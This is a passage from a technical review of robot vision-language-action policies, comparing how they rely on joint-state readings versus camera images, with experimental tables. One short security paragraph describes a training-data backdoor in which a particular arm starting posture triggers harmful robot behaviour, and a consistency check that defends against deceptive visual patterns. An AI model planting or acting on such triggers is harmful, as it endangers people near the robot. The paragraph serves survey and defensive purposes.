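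It is unclear how much the phases themselves contribute. The published algorithm averages $\rho$ over each batch of 128 training samples. If the batches are random, their averages are similar, and GAP comes close to shrinking every state-branch step by the same factor. The paper also states that a small $\lambda$ suppresses the state branch too little, but in the formula a small $\lambda$ suppresses it more, so the code may differ from the formula. The choice of phases did affect the results, however. In one comparison, success on assembly was 96% with GAP and 83% when people, not the algorithm, marked the transitions.

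### Results with and without GAP

The table gives success rates in simulation, averaged over five random seeds. The policies with two inputs simply concatenate the image and state features.

| Task | Images only | Images and state | Images and state, with GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 91.8% | 78.4% | 94.2% |
| Assembly | 82.6% | 74.6% | 94.2% |
| Disassembly | 84.4% | 79.6% | 91.4% |
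| Push an object behind a wall | 63.2% | 54.4% | 73.6% |
| Bin picking | 63.2% | 48.8% | 70.4% |
| Put a hammer in a drawer | 85.8% | 78.6% | 91.0% |
| Stack cubes | 65.8% | 54.6% | 77.6% |
| Thread a pin | 43.6% | 33.2% | 53.0% |

Adding state lowered success on every task, by about 10 points on average. With GAP, the policies that had state did better than those without it, so state does contain useful information. The pattern was the same on six real-robot tasks, where the image-only policies succeeded in 76 of 120 total attempts, the ordinary two-input policies in 52 of 120 and the GAP policies in 99 of 120.

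Tests with altered scenes also suggest that the ordinary two-input policy made less use of the images. When Lu and colleagues moved the objects outside the training range, the two-input policy's success at bin picking fell from 49% to 32%, while the image-only policy's fell from 63% to 59%. Colour changes affected the image-only policy more. On the assembly task, unfamiliar object colours and coloured lighting lowered its success from 83% to 75% and 73% respectively, while the two-input policy stayed at about 75%.

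The most direct evidence for the gradient argument comes from testing the image branch separately. Lu and colleagues froze the image branch of a trained two-input policy and trained a new policy head on its features alone. The resulting policy succeeded at assembly 61% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on images from the start. An image branch trained with GAP reached 74%. With the objects in unfamiliar positions, the figures were 45% without GAP and 69% with it. The image branch had learned less when it trained alongside state, and GAP recovered part of the loss.

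However, the gradient argument does not predict when state input will reduce performance. It should apply equally whether the policy adds or concatenates the two sets of features. Yet with addition, the ordinary two-input policy reached 95% on assembly, compared with 82% for images alone in that comparison. On cube stacking, addition did worse than concatenation. So the outcome depends heavily on the task and on how the network combines its inputs.

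### From small policies to VLAs

These were mostly small policies. In simulation, their image branch combined a standard 18-layer image network with a four-layer transformer, and on the simpler tasks they trained for about two hours on 100 demonstrations. They also received the five most recent observations, so the state branch could easily infer the arm's recent motion. This is one of the conditions under which Wen and colleagues expect copying, and it does not hold for π0 in the same way. Each policy also learned from a single type of robot, while VLAs often train on data from many.

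Lu and colleagues tested only one VLA, Octo. *Octo (2024)* describes it as a transformer policy pretrained on 800,000 recorded robot trajectories. Its developers had already noticed that policies given state generally seemed to perform worse than those without it, and they suspected causal confusion. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Octo on four of the simulated tasks. It averaged 83% with images alone, 73% with images and state, and 90% with both inputs and GAP. They applied GAP only to the part that processes state before it enters the transformer, because the transformer mixes the inputs. Unlike π0, Octo did not start from a pretrained vision-language model, so the result may not carry over to policies like π0.

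None of these experiments measured false completion. Lu and colleagues report success rates, which don't show whether a failed policy went back for the object, froze or carried on with an empty gripper. Their account makes false completion plausible, but direct evidence requires testing trained policies when joint readings and images conflict.

GAP also fits the dropped-bottle case poorly. A bottle can fall while the arm is carrying it steadily towards the basket, and nothing in a successful demonstration marks that moment as a transition, so GAP assigns it a low $\rho$ and restrains the state branch least there. The swapping experiment can't reveal a problem at such moments either, because nothing went wrong with the part while the arm was moving forward. GAP might still help after a drop, since it slows the state branch everywhere and improves the image features, but Lu and colleagues did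 not test this.

### Evidence-gated regularization

*Sensing Which Modality Matters* (Yang, Romeres and colleagues, September 2026) presents a training remedy that decides which sensors matter at each moment based on the objects they detect. It reports two failures in policies with several cameras. A mobile robot navigating with its head camera could stall when an object appeared in front of its wrist cameras, which normally showed only the floor. When a shelf board blocked the head camera's view of a target, the robot stopped or moved erratically even though a wrist camera could still see the target.

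The evidence-gated regularization method gives each camera an evidence score $E$ between 0 and 1 for every training frame. The score depends on how much of the picture the relevant objects cover. If the task is to put a can in a bin, the can's area counts in full, while the bin's area is multiplied by 0.3 and counts only if the can is also visible. The program then divides each camera's total by the highest total among the cameras. For touch sensors, the score depends on contact or on how similar the current touch pattern is to the target pattern.

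Yang and colleagues add two terms to the usual flow-matching loss of π0.5:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{FM}} + 0.2\,\mathcal L_{\text{inv}} + 0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{suff}}.$$

The invariance term $\mathcal L_{\text{inv}}$ applies to sensors with a score below 0.2. The program covers parts of such a sensor's image with random noise and penalises any change in the policy's output. The sufficiency term $\mathcal L_{\text{suff}}$ applies to sensors with a score above 0.5. Here the program corrupts all the other sensors and again penalises any change. Both terms use the squared difference between the two outputs:

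$$\left\| v_\theta(o_t) - v_\theta(o_t^{\text{corrupted}}) \right\|^2.$$

Each term's weight grows as the score moves further past its threshold, and neither term applies between 0.2 and 0.5. The method adds two runs of the network to each training step but no computation when the robot is operating.

Yang and colleagues tested 36 short manipulation skills in simulation, with 20 attempts at each. They also ran four tasks on a real two-armed robot, with ten attempts at each task per condition.

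| Test condition | Simulation: π0.5 | Simulation: with the method | Real robot: π0.5 | Real robot: with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors intact | 12.5% | 16.4% | 28 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Uninformative sensor corrupted | 9.4% | 16.5% | 21 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Only one informative sensor intact | 2.8% | 6.1% | 10 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

The gains with corrupted sensors were statistically significant in both settings, but those with all sensors intact were not. When Yang and colleagues placed an unfamiliar object in a camera's view on the real robot, success rose from 12 to 34 out of 40. In the same test on a second robot with touch sensors, it rose from 11 to 14 out of 20, which could be chance. A simpler alternative, randomly removing sensor inputs during training, lowered simulated success to 7.5% with all sensors intact. The evidence score therefore seems to matter, though even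 the best simulated results are low.

The method gives no evidence score to joint readings, so it does not directly address the imbalance between state and vision. Extending it to joint readings would be difficult, because a policy generally needs the arm's current posture to compute how to reach a target, and training it to ignore posture could damage ordinary control. Both added terms make the policy's outputs more alike for two versions of the same frame, but neither trains it to act differently when the bottle is on the table instead of in the gripper.

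## Experiments that set joint readings against camera images

In an ordinary episode, the joint readings and the camera images indicate the same next action, so success rates do not show which input a policy relies on. Researchers can find out by creating a state-vision conflict, in which the joint readings indicate one next action and the images another. They can also alter one input and see how the predicted actions change. The main experiment on false completion uses both methods.

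### A gripper closed beside the cup

Li and colleagues trained π0 to pick up a cup from a plate and put it in a box, using a real arm with six joints and a two-finger gripper. The policy received images from a main camera and a wrist camera, six joint positions and one gripper value. To create the conflict, they made the gripper close too early, near the cup but not around it. The arm could then continue to the box without the cup or go back for it.

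They ran 50 trials with the usual inputs and 50 with state masking, which here means replacing all seven state values with zeros. They also measured how often each version completed the ordinary task, without the early closing.

| Input to π0 | Went on to the box | 95% interval | Returned to the cup | Success on the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and state | 46 of 50 (92%) | 81–97% | 4 of 50 | 70% |
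| Images, with state set to zeros | 17 of 50 (34%) | 22–48% | 33 of 50 | 40% |

The gap between 92% and 34% is far too large to be chance, with a 95% interval of about 40 to 71 percentage points. The state input π0 received therefore strongly affected whether it went back for the cup.

Li and colleagues conclude that over-reliance on state is the main cause of false completion. But the masked policy still went on to the box in a third of the trials, so the error can occur without a reading that indicates a closed gripper. Closed fingers next to a cup may look much like fingers holding it, so the images themselves could mislead the policy. It is also odd that all 100 trials fit one of the two outcomes. The masked policy failed 60% of its ordinary attempts, so one would expect the arm to stall or wander sometimes.

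The fall in ordinary success from 70% to 40% is harder to judge because Li and colleagues do not give the number of trials. If they ran ten trials each, as they did for each task in their main real-robot comparison, the result would be 7 successes against 4, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation if they ran 50 trials each.

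### What the gripper reading contained

Li and colleagues describe a conflict in which the robot's state indicates that the gripper has grasped the cup while the images show that it has not. This description is only partly right, because an empty gripper closes further than one holding a cup, so the gripper value may also have contained evidence of the failure.

Their own robot uses the gripper's width to detect a grasp. In a separate test, they make the arm drop the cup on purpose. A program in this test monitors the width and registers a grasp once the fingers have closed beyond a threshold, but an empty gripper would also pass that threshold.

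π0 could easily have learned a similar rule. Suppose the gripper value is 1 when open, 0.5 when closed around the cup and 0 when fully closed. In successful demonstrations, the value is near 1 while the arm approaches the cup and near 0.5 while it carries the cup to the box. The rule "go to the box if the value is below 0.75" fits these demonstrations perfectly. So does "go to the box if the value is between 0.4 and 0.6". They differ for an empty closed gripper, but no successful demonstration contains one, so the training loss gives no reason to prefer the second rule.

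In the 46 trials, π0 may therefore have misinterpreted an unfamiliar gripper value as well as given the images too little weight. These problems would need different remedies, because demonstrations of empty grasps could teach a policy to interpret the gripper value correctly without making it rely more on vision.

Li and colleagues do not say whether the gripper holds the cup by its body or its thin rim, or whether the policy receives the measured or the commanded gripper opening. It is therefore unclear how much evidence the gripper-opening value contained.

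A cleaner test would leave the gripper empty but give the policy the exact joint readings recorded during a successful grasp, so that only the images could reveal the failure. Researchers could also do the reverse, giving the policy the reading for an open gripper while the gripper holds the cup firmly. A policy that relies mainly on joint readings should then try to grasp the cup it is already holding.

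### Zeros in place of joint readings

Li and colleagues describe masking as "zeroing out the state input" and mention no retraining, so the policy had probably learned with real joint readings and then received zeros when it ran.

Replacing the state with zeros gives the policy a false reading, which alone could explain the lower success on the ordinary task. Robot-learning software usually rescales each reading by its average and spread in the training data. Zeros inserted after this step describe an arm that stays in its average posture for the whole episode, while zeros inserted before it describe an arm with every joint at its zero angle, a posture that may not appear in any demonstration. The experiment therefore does not establish that state contains information that "vision alone cannot recover", as Li and colleagues put it.

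The zeros also make the conflict test harder to interpret. Some robots use 0 for an open gripper and others use it for a closed one. If 0 meant "open" here, masking replaced a reading that suggested going to the box with one that suggested grasping the cup. The 33 returns to the cup could then be more examples of the policy following state. If 0 meant "closed", the returns would be much better evidence that masking made the policy follow the images.

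Training a second policy without state avoids this ambiguity. Zhao and colleagues insist on such comparisons for this reason. In their tests, π0.5 averaged 57.7% with state in its prompt and 54.6% without it. This small gap suggests that much of the 30-point loss in the cup experiment could come from the zeros, although the two studies used different tasks and policies.

Li and colleagues also masked state on the 40 simulated tasks of the four LIBERO suites. Average success fell from 94.2% to 90.5%. It dropped by 2.0 points on LIBERO-Spatial, 3.0 on LIBERO-Object, 5.2 on LIBERO-Goal and 4.6 on LIBERO-Long. They consider this consistent with the real-robot result, since removing state lowered success in both cases.

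The small loss suggests the opposite, though. If the policy was trained with state and then given zeros, a 3.7-point drop would mean that it could do almost everything from images and the instruction, which is hard to reconcile with state dominating. If Li and colleagues instead retrained it for this test, the result shows only that π0 can learn these tasks without state. The 94.2% average is exactly the figure that Kim and colleagues had already listed for π0 in 2025, so the two averages may also come from different training runs.

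Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, found a much larger effect in a small policy with about 109 million active parameters. Removing state cut its success from 99.6% to 18.2% on LIBERO-Object, from 96.8% to 44.0% on LIBERO-Goal and from 85.2% to 2.0% on LIBERO-Long, largely because the arm could no longer grasp objects properly. Removing visual input reduced success on LIBERO-Long to 31.8% in one version of the test and 53.2% in another, but the arm could still reach for objects in the simpler suites. Chen and colleagues point out that LIBERO-Object keeps its layouts fixed, so a policy can solve it largely from state and the task context. Masking effects range from 3 points to more than 80, so a result for one policy is weak evidence about another.

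### The grasp-state probe in VREgo

Yu (2026), in *VREgo*, altered a single value and left everything else unchanged. The policy had learned from 40 demonstrations by a person wearing a virtual-reality headset. A simulated arm had to put a red block on a tray and then a green cube on the block. The policy's inputs were an image, the position and orientation of the hand, estimated object positions, and a grasp state that was either open or closed. It predicted 50 steps at a time, and the arm carried out eight of them before the policy predicted again.

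Yu took one episode, in which the policy made 155 predictions, and repeated each prediction with altered inputs. Flipping the grasp state in the input flipped the first predicted grasp step in 146 of the 155 cases. The policy nearly always predicted that the gripper would stay in whichever state the input indicated, open or closed. Blanking the image or redrawing the gripper in it did not change that step.

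The dependence on grasp state caused failures to release the block. With the gripper closed, 144 of the 155 predictions included letting go, but always at step 48. The arm carried out only the first eight steps and stood still during them, so the next observation was the same and the policy again scheduled the release for step 48. In 49 of 100 test layouts, this policy put the block on the tray and never let go of it.

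In these cases, the arm had stopped but the cube was not on the block. In the episode Yu examined, the policy was still predicting the release that had to come next. Anyone who treated stillness as a declaration of completion would count all these cases as false completions.

The probe covers one policy in one simulated episode. Its 155 predictions are not independent, because the arm stood still for much of the time and many of the observations were nearly identical. When the image was blank, the policy still received the objects' positions separately.

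On a demonstration that Yu had kept out of training, blanking the image shifted the predicted hand positions by 5 to 10 mm. So in this policy the image influenced where the hand went, while the grasp state largely determined whether the gripper opened or closed. A single measure of which input dominates the policy overall would miss this difference.

Yu greatly reduced the problem without changing the network or its inputs, mainly by rewriting the recorded hand movements and removing most of the frames in which the hand paused. After retraining, the arm held the block to the end in an average of 5.5 out of 100 layouts. When it also completed each planned release before predicting again, these failures disappeared. Developers can therefore fix some failures caused by a strong dependence on state by changing the training data and the timing of predictions.

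The retrained policy sometimes failed in a way that looks exactly like the dropped-bottle case. It closed the gripper several centimetres short of the cube, then moved the empty gripper to the block. The cause was outside the network, in the software that supplied object positions. Whenever the gripper closed within 20 cm of an object, the software treated the nearest object as attached to the hand, so the policy received a position for the cube that placed it in the gripper. An arm that carries an empty gripper to the goal may therefore be responding correctly to a wrong estimate of the object's position.

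### Images against instructions

Several studies report that vision dominates in VLAs, which seems to contradict the cup experiment. The best known is *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026). In an earlier abstract, Grant and colleagues describe more than 25,000 runs with π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and ACT (a small policy that takes no instruction) and conclude that "vision completely dominates language".

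The current version covers more than 420,000 runs with five VLAs and ACT, and it reaches a more limited conclusion, that the instruction matters when the scene alone does not show the task. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on LIBERO-Object and from 92.6% to 5.8% on LIBERO-Goal, where every task uses the same scene.

Both versions compare images with instructions, so they do not test how a policy weighs joint readings against images. A policy could rely more on images than on words and still rely most on joint readings. The findings of Grant and colleagues are therefore compatible with state-dominant bias but do not support it.

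Grant and colleagues mainly use activation injection, which records the network's internal features during one run and writes them over the corresponding features during another. Without an instruction, π0.5 succeeded in only 6.0% of LIBERO-Goal episodes. Injecting features from successful runs into its vision-language part raised this to 80.0%. They attribute the recovery to vision. But the successful runs had an instruction, and π0.5 normally processes joint readings in its prompt, so the injected features could contain information from the images, the instruction and the joint readings.

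Another test is more relevant to empty-handed movement. Grant and colleagues recorded features from the part of π0.5 that generates actions while a real arm picked up an object. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm and injected the recorded features. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old location and either grasped whatever was there or closed its gripper on nothing. Without the injection, it went to the object's new location.

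The injected runs cannot show that π0.5 normally neglects its cameras, because the injection overwrites features that would otherwise reflect the current images. The runs without injection are more informative. Joint readings do not contain an object's position, so an arm that finds an object in a new place must be using vision. π0.5 evidently uses vision when it reaches for an object, but it might not after losing its grip, because the joint readings then match those of a normal carry.

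### Measuring the effect of vision on each action

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework*, do compare images with state. Their method, infer-diagnose-refine (IDR), runs a trained policy three times at every step. The first run uses the real images $v_t$, state $s_t$ and instruction $\ell$. The second replaces the images with zeros, and the third replaces the state with zeros. The differences between the predicted actions give the effect of each input:

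$$\Delta_{\text{img}} = \pi(v_t, s_t, \ell) - \pi(0, s_t, \ell), \qquad \Delta_{\text{state}} = \pi(v_t, s_t, \ell) - \pi(v_t, 0, \ell).$$

The length of each difference, $E = \lVert \Delta \rVert$, measures how much the action changes. After averaging these lengths over all time steps, Zhang and colleagues calculate the visual share:

$$R_{\text{img}} = \frac{E_{\text{img}}}{E_{\text{img}} + E_{\text{state}}}.$$

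On LIBERO, images had a larger effect than state in π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and VLA-Adapter, a small VLA. State had the larger effect in X-VLA, but this changed with the test environment.

| Environment for X-VLA | Effect of images | Effect of state | Visual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 0.67 | 1.59 | 29.6% |
| SIMPLER, WidowX robot | 0.62 | 0.76 | 44.9% |
| CALVIN | 0.61 | 0.60 | 50.4% |
| SIMPLER, Google robot, varied scenes | 1.18 | 0.09 | 92.9% |
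| SIMPLER, Google robot, scenes matched to real images | 0.99 | 0.07 | 93.4% |

These results are evidence against the idea that state dominates VLAs in general. They do not directly contradict the cup experiment, because Zhang and colleagues did not run IDR on π0. They also used published weights, so if X-VLA's developers trained separate versions for these environments, training could explain part of the difference in X-VLA's results between them.

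The visual share has the same weakness as state masking, because zeros are an unfamiliar input. A black image may also be much further from the training data than a state of zeros, which would inflate the apparent effect of vision. The share also combines all parts of the action. Suppose removing the images changes only the hand's movement, by 0.8, and removing state changes only the gripper command, by 0.3. The visual share is then 73%, even though state alone determines whether the gripper opens. The VREgo policy shows that this kind of split can occur.

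IDR then uses the measured effects to adjust the action. When the effect of the images falls below a threshold, set at about the average effect, IDR adds 8% of $\Delta_{\text{img}}$ to the prediction, along with a small, capped correction based on $\Delta_{\text{state}}$. If a policy would move the hand 10 mm to the right with images and 5 mm without them, the visual correction increases the movement to 10.4 mm.

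This raised π0.5's average success on LIBERO from 96.25% to 97.50%. On a real two-armed robot with a different VLA, average success rose from 56.5% to 75.3%. In X-VLA, state had the larger effect on LIBERO, but when Zhang and colleagues made state the main basis for the correction, success fell from 96.05% to 77.35%. An input can therefore strongly affect a policy's actions without being a good basis for correcting them.

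IDR would probably help little if a policy barely responded to a fallen bottle, because the correction is a fraction of the policy's response to the images. $\Delta_{\text{img}}$ also reflects everything in view, including the basket and the arm. A test for false completion could compare the policy's predictions for two images that differ only in whether the bottle is in the gripper or on the table, with the same joint readings. If the predicted actions were nearly identical, the policy would not be using the visual evidence that the bottle had fallen.

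### Security

Attackers can exploit a policy's reliance on joint readings. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that tamper with the training data so that a particular starting posture of the arm triggers harmful behaviour, with nothing unusual visible in the scene. Joint readings can also help defend a robot. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) compares where the joint readings place the arm in the camera image with where the policy's visual features locate it. A mismatch suggests that someone has put a deceptive pattern in view, and the system then suppresses the suspicious parts of the image. On a real robot under such an attack, this raised success from 5 to 16 out of 20 trials. The check concerns only the robot's own position, so it does not cover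 attacks that disguise objects and would not detect a dropped bottle.

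## What happens when joint readings are removed, blurred or fed in elsewhere

Several groups have trained one policy with state and another without it, which avoids giving a policy unfamiliar zeros, as state masking does. Removing state greatly raised success rates in one study, made little difference in others and sometimes lowered them. These studies don't count false completions, so they show how much policies depend on state but not whether a policy would go back for a dropped object.

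### One task at three table heights

Juntu Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, fine-tuned π0 on a real robot to pick up a pen and put it in a holder. (A different Zhao, Yiren, led the 2026 comparison of state inputs.) All 300 demonstrations, about five hours of data, used a table 80 cm high. The state included the height of the hand. The results table shows the number of successes in 30 trials at each table height.

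| What π0 received | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| State, shifted by hand to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| State, with random noise on the hand's height in training | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| No state | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| No state, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

Shifting the state by hand is the most informative of these tests. When the table is 10 cm higher, subtracting 10 cm from the reported height gives π0 the reading it would have received with the table at 80 cm. The cameras and scene were the same as in the failed trials, and the altered reading, unlike a row of zeros, resembled the training data, so the height reading caused the failures.

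Correct state was still useful. At 90 cm, π0 succeeded in all 30 trials with the shifted state but in only 17 when trained without state. The version trained without state made up the difference only when two wide-angle cameras, above and below the hand, gave it a better view.

Juntu Zhao and colleagues blurred the state by adding a random error of up to 5 cm to the hand's height during training. The training data then included readings that would be correct for tables between 75 and 85 cm. The policy did better on a 72 cm table than on a 90 cm one, perhaps because 72 cm is 3 cm outside that range and 90 cm is 5 cm outside it.

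Real variation in table height helped less than noise. With wide-angle cameras, π0 averaged 63.3% over the two new heights after training with noise, but only 11.7% after training on demonstrations at every centimetre from 75 to 84 cm. This is probably because noise weakens the link between the reported height and the right action, while in real demonstrations the reading is always correct and remains a good predictor. Spencer and colleagues' argument favours wider data, but here a modest widening barely carried over to heights 3 to 6 cm outside the training range.

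The effect extended beyond π0 and pens. Two smaller policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, never succeeded at the new heights with state, but succeeded in 93.3% and 86.7% of trials without it. In a shirt-folding test with one or both arms moved 15 cm, removing state raised π0's success from 18.3% to 83.4%. Removing state made almost no difference in the original layouts, where π0 succeeded every time at all three pick-and-place tasks with or without it.

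Images can mislead a policy in the same way. On a table 100 cm high, the state-free policy failed every time with its overhead camera and succeeded every time without it. The wrist cameras rise with the hand, so their view of the pen stays about the same, while the overhead view changes with the table's height. Juntu Zhao and colleagues also report that changing the background may require more fine-tuning, and that on two-armed robots the unused arm occasionally moved unexpectedly.

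### Why the actions had to be relative hand motions

State-free π0 coped with new heights only because of how it expressed its actions. Each action was a displacement $\Delta p_t$ of the hand from its current pose $p_t$, its position and orientation:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t \oplus \Delta p_t,$$

where $\oplus$ combines the two movements. Suppose the hand is 5 cm above the pen. The wrist camera gives the same picture whether the table is at 80 or 90 cm, and moving 5 cm down is right in both cases. The policy does not need the height.

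If the actions are absolute positions, the policy has to output the gripper's height. It learned to close the gripper at the level of an 80 cm table. Given the same picture on a 72 cm table, it closes the gripper 8 cm above the pen, and on a 90 cm table it aims for a point inside the table.

Relative joint angles fail for a less obvious reason. The hand's displacement depends on the current joint angles $\theta_t$ as well as on the change in them:

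$$\Delta p_t = f(\Delta\theta_t, \theta_t).$$

If an arm is a single one-metre link that turns at the shoulder, turning it up 0.1 radians from horizontal raises the hand by about 10 cm. The same turn from 30 degrees above horizontal raises the hand by about 8.4 cm and pulls it back by about 5 cm. A policy without proprioceptive state can receive the same wrist image in both postures and output the same turn, but the hand would move differently.

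Juntu Zhao and colleagues tested policies without state input, using relative and absolute versions of both hand motions and joint angles. All four versions succeeded every time in the training layout. At new table heights, relative hand motions succeeded 98.4% of the time and the other three never did. When the pen holder moved 5 or 10 cm sideways, relative hand motions succeeded 58.4% of the time and the others again scored zero. The zero scores for relative joint angles are surprising, because an 8 cm shift changes the arm's posture only modestly and each new image gives the policy a chance to correct its course.

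"State-free" describes only the network, since the robot's controller still needs the measured pose to carry out each displacement. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the policy's use of joint readings from the controller's by adding random noise to the hand pose that the policy receives, with a standard deviation of up to 5 cm and 8 degrees, while the controller kept the true values. In other tests they raised or lowered the table by up to 10 cm.

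| Policy | Actions | Ordinary success | Strongest noise on hand pose | Table moved 10 cm: LIBERO-Spatial | Table moved 10 cm: LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | relative | 96.9% | 96.8% | 88.2% | 69.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | relative | 96.6% | 94.7% | 52.0% | 43.2% |
| π0 | relative | 91.9% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 56.6% |
| X-VLA | absolute | 97.6% | 77.7% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

The three policies with relative actions barely needed an accurate hand pose, but the controller did. When Cui and colleagues added 2 cm of noise to the controller's input, OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Spatial was 47.0%, compared with 96.0% when only the policy received that noise. X-VLA, which outputs absolute poses, lost 20 points from noise in its own input and nearly always failed when the table moved. When Zhang and colleagues instead replaced each input with zeros, X-VLA was also the policy in which state had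 a larger effect than images on LIBERO. X-VLA differs from the other policies in training data and chunk length as well as action format, and Cui and colleagues call the link between action format and sensitivity to pose errors an association.

π0 kept most of its success on LIBERO-Spatial when the table moved 10 cm, but failed all 60 trials at new heights in the pen task. Both versions used state and relative hand motions. The training data probably explains much of the gap. The pen policy learned one task at one height, where the height of the hand nearly determines the next action. The LIBERO version learned many tasks with different objects and layouts, where it does not.

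Cui and colleagues added no noise to the gripper reading. The noise they did add varied around the true value from step to step, whereas a new table height shifts every reading in the same direction. Their results therefore do not rule out that the gripper value misled π0 in the cup experiment.

### Five ways to feed in one frame of state

In the 2026 comparison, Yiren Zhao and colleagues kept π0.5's backbone, data and action format fixed and changed only the state input. They trained a version without state and five versions with it:

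- The state prompt, π0.5's usual method, writes the rounded readings into the text prompt.
- The language-model prefix adds a continuous state token after the images and words.
- The action prefix puts a state token in front of the action tokens, much as π0 does.
- The state expert processes state in a separate transformer, which exchanges information with the action module.
- Feature modulation uses state to rescale and shift the action module's internal features at every layer.

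Each version was tested in a simulated kitchen on 45 short tasks, with 50 attempts at each. The tasks formed three families of 15, and each family had its own trained policy.

| State input | Moving objects | Doors and drawers | Knobs and switches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 62.7% | 39.5% | 54.6% |
| State prompt | 68.7% | 64.3% | 40.3% | 57.7% |
| Language-model prefix | 63.2% | 68.8% | 38.3% | 56.8% |
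| Action prefix | 61.7% | 65.9% | 39.6% | 55.7% |
| State expert | 61.6% | 68.5% | 42.8% | 57.6% |
| Feature modulation | 64.3% | 68.2% | 40.3% | 57.6% |

Every version with state did slightly better on average than the no-state policy, but only the state prompt's gain has a 95% interval that excludes zero, and only just (0.2 to 6.1 points). With five comparisons, one such interval is weak evidence. The gains are also not independent, because all five are measured against the same no-state policy. If that policy's training run happened to go badly, every state input would look helpful. The intervals cover variation between tasks but not between training runs, and most of the results come from a single run.

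The state in these tests also included the position of the robot's wheeled base in the kitchen, so some of the benefit may come from knowing where the robot is. A fixed arm would not get that part of the benefit.

### Adding recent readings

Yiren Zhao and colleagues also tested the policies with histories of up to 96 frames. Short histories generally helped on the 45 tasks, but long ones did not, and they badly hurt performance on knobs and switches, especially when fed into the language model.

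The gain was larger on 20 longer tasks, each with two or three steps. Without state, the policy completed 28.4% of them.

| State input on the longer tasks | 1 frame | 8 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Action prefix | 28.2% | 39.0% |
| Language-model prefix | 34.4% | 33.8% |
| State expert | 25.8% | 28.0% |
| Feature modulation | 27.8% | 32.2% |

One frame worked best in the language model and eight frames worked best in the action module. The extra tokens alone could have helped the action prefix, so Yiren Zhao and colleagues also trained a version that received eight copies of the current frame. It reached 30.8%, so most of the gain came from real changes in the readings over time. With joint angles instead of hand poses, the same pattern appeared, but the action prefix's advantage over the language-model prefix at eight frames almost vanished (36.2% against 35.8%). The evidence for using the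 action module is therefore weaker than the evidence for including a short history.

In a task called PrepareToast, the robot has to place two items and then close a cabinet. The one-frame policy placed both items in 64% of 50 matched episodes, and the eight-frame policy in 68%. But the one-frame policy closed the cabinet in only 30%, compared with 56% for the eight-frame policy. To test when the eight-frame policy used its history, the history was replaced with copies of the current frame. This changed the predicted actions about five times as much at the boundary between two steps as within a step.

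Recent readings helped most when the arm had to do something new, which is not what Wen and colleagues' work on copying might suggest. This is probably because the readings show which step the arm has just finished. That helps in an ordinary episode, but after a drop the arm's recent path still matches a normal carry, so a policy that infers its progress from its own movements might be more prone to false completion. But the history would also contain the sudden narrowing of the gripper, which could reveal the drop. Yiren Zhao and colleagues tested neither possibility.

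### How state changes the prediction

Their appendix traces the effect of state inside the trained networks. For 180 moments from the demonstrations, they ran each policy with real state and again with the state signal turned off, keeping the images, the instruction and the starting noise the same. Let $\hat a^{\text{true}}$ and $\hat a^{\text{off}}$ be the two predictions and $a^*$ the demonstrated action. They compared the correction that state made with the correction that was needed:

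$$c = \hat a^{\text{true}} - \hat a^{\text{off}}, \qquad r = a^* - \hat a^{\text{off}}.$$

The cosine of the angle between $c$ and $r$ is 1 if state moved the prediction straight towards the demonstrated action, and 0 if state moved it at right angles to that direction. With one frame, the cosine was 0.245 for the language-model prefix and 0.079 for the action prefix. With eight frames, the cosine for the action prefix rose to 0.270, and the size of its correction rose from 17% to 38% of the size needed. On average, state moved the predictions partly towards the demonstrated action, but mostly in other directions.

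Feeding state into the language model also changed how the network processed the image. Turning that input off redistributed 17.3% of the instruction tokens' attention among parts of the image, averaged over the last six layers. State in the action module had no such effect because it enters after the network has computed the image features. As with state masking, some of the correction may only repair damage done by turning state off.

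### Results from VLANeXt

Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their own model, VLANeXt. They trained it on LIBERO-Spatial and tested it on both LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Plus, which introduces changes the policy wasn't trained on, including changes to the camera, the arm's starting posture and the lighting.

| Added input | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Plus, all changes | Camera moved | Starting posture changed |
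|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 80.5% | 64.9% | 54.0% |
| State to the language model | 98.0% | 87.7% | 87.2% | 62.2% |
| Past actions to the action module | 96.2% | 83.4% | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Both | 97.6% | 84.8% | 77.9% | 73.4% |

They conclude that state should go into the language model, and suggest that feeding an input to the action module may make the actions depend less on images. They also think this explains why Juntu Zhao and colleagues did better without state, since π0 receives state beside the action tokens. But in their own tests the action module received past actions instead of joint readings, so they changed both the content and the location of the input. Yiren Zhao's comparison kept the content the same, and feeding one frame of state to the action module had roughly no effect.

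Wu and colleagues found a smaller effect when they removed state from five other versions of VLANeXt, with different sizes and training methods. Average success over the four ordinary LIBERO suites fell by 0.6 to 3.0 points.

### Using state to choose image regions

State can also help decide which parts of an image the network processes. In *Think Proprioceptively*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first tested simpler ways of supplying state on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that scores a policy by the average number of tasks the robot completes out of five in a row. A policy without state scored 4.44, as did one that fed state to the action module. Projecting state into the language model lowered the score to 4.15. Rounding each reading and representing it with an existing entry in the language model's vocabulary gave 4.48, but what appears to be the same set-up scored 4.45 in another of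 their comparisons, so the gain is too small to mean much.

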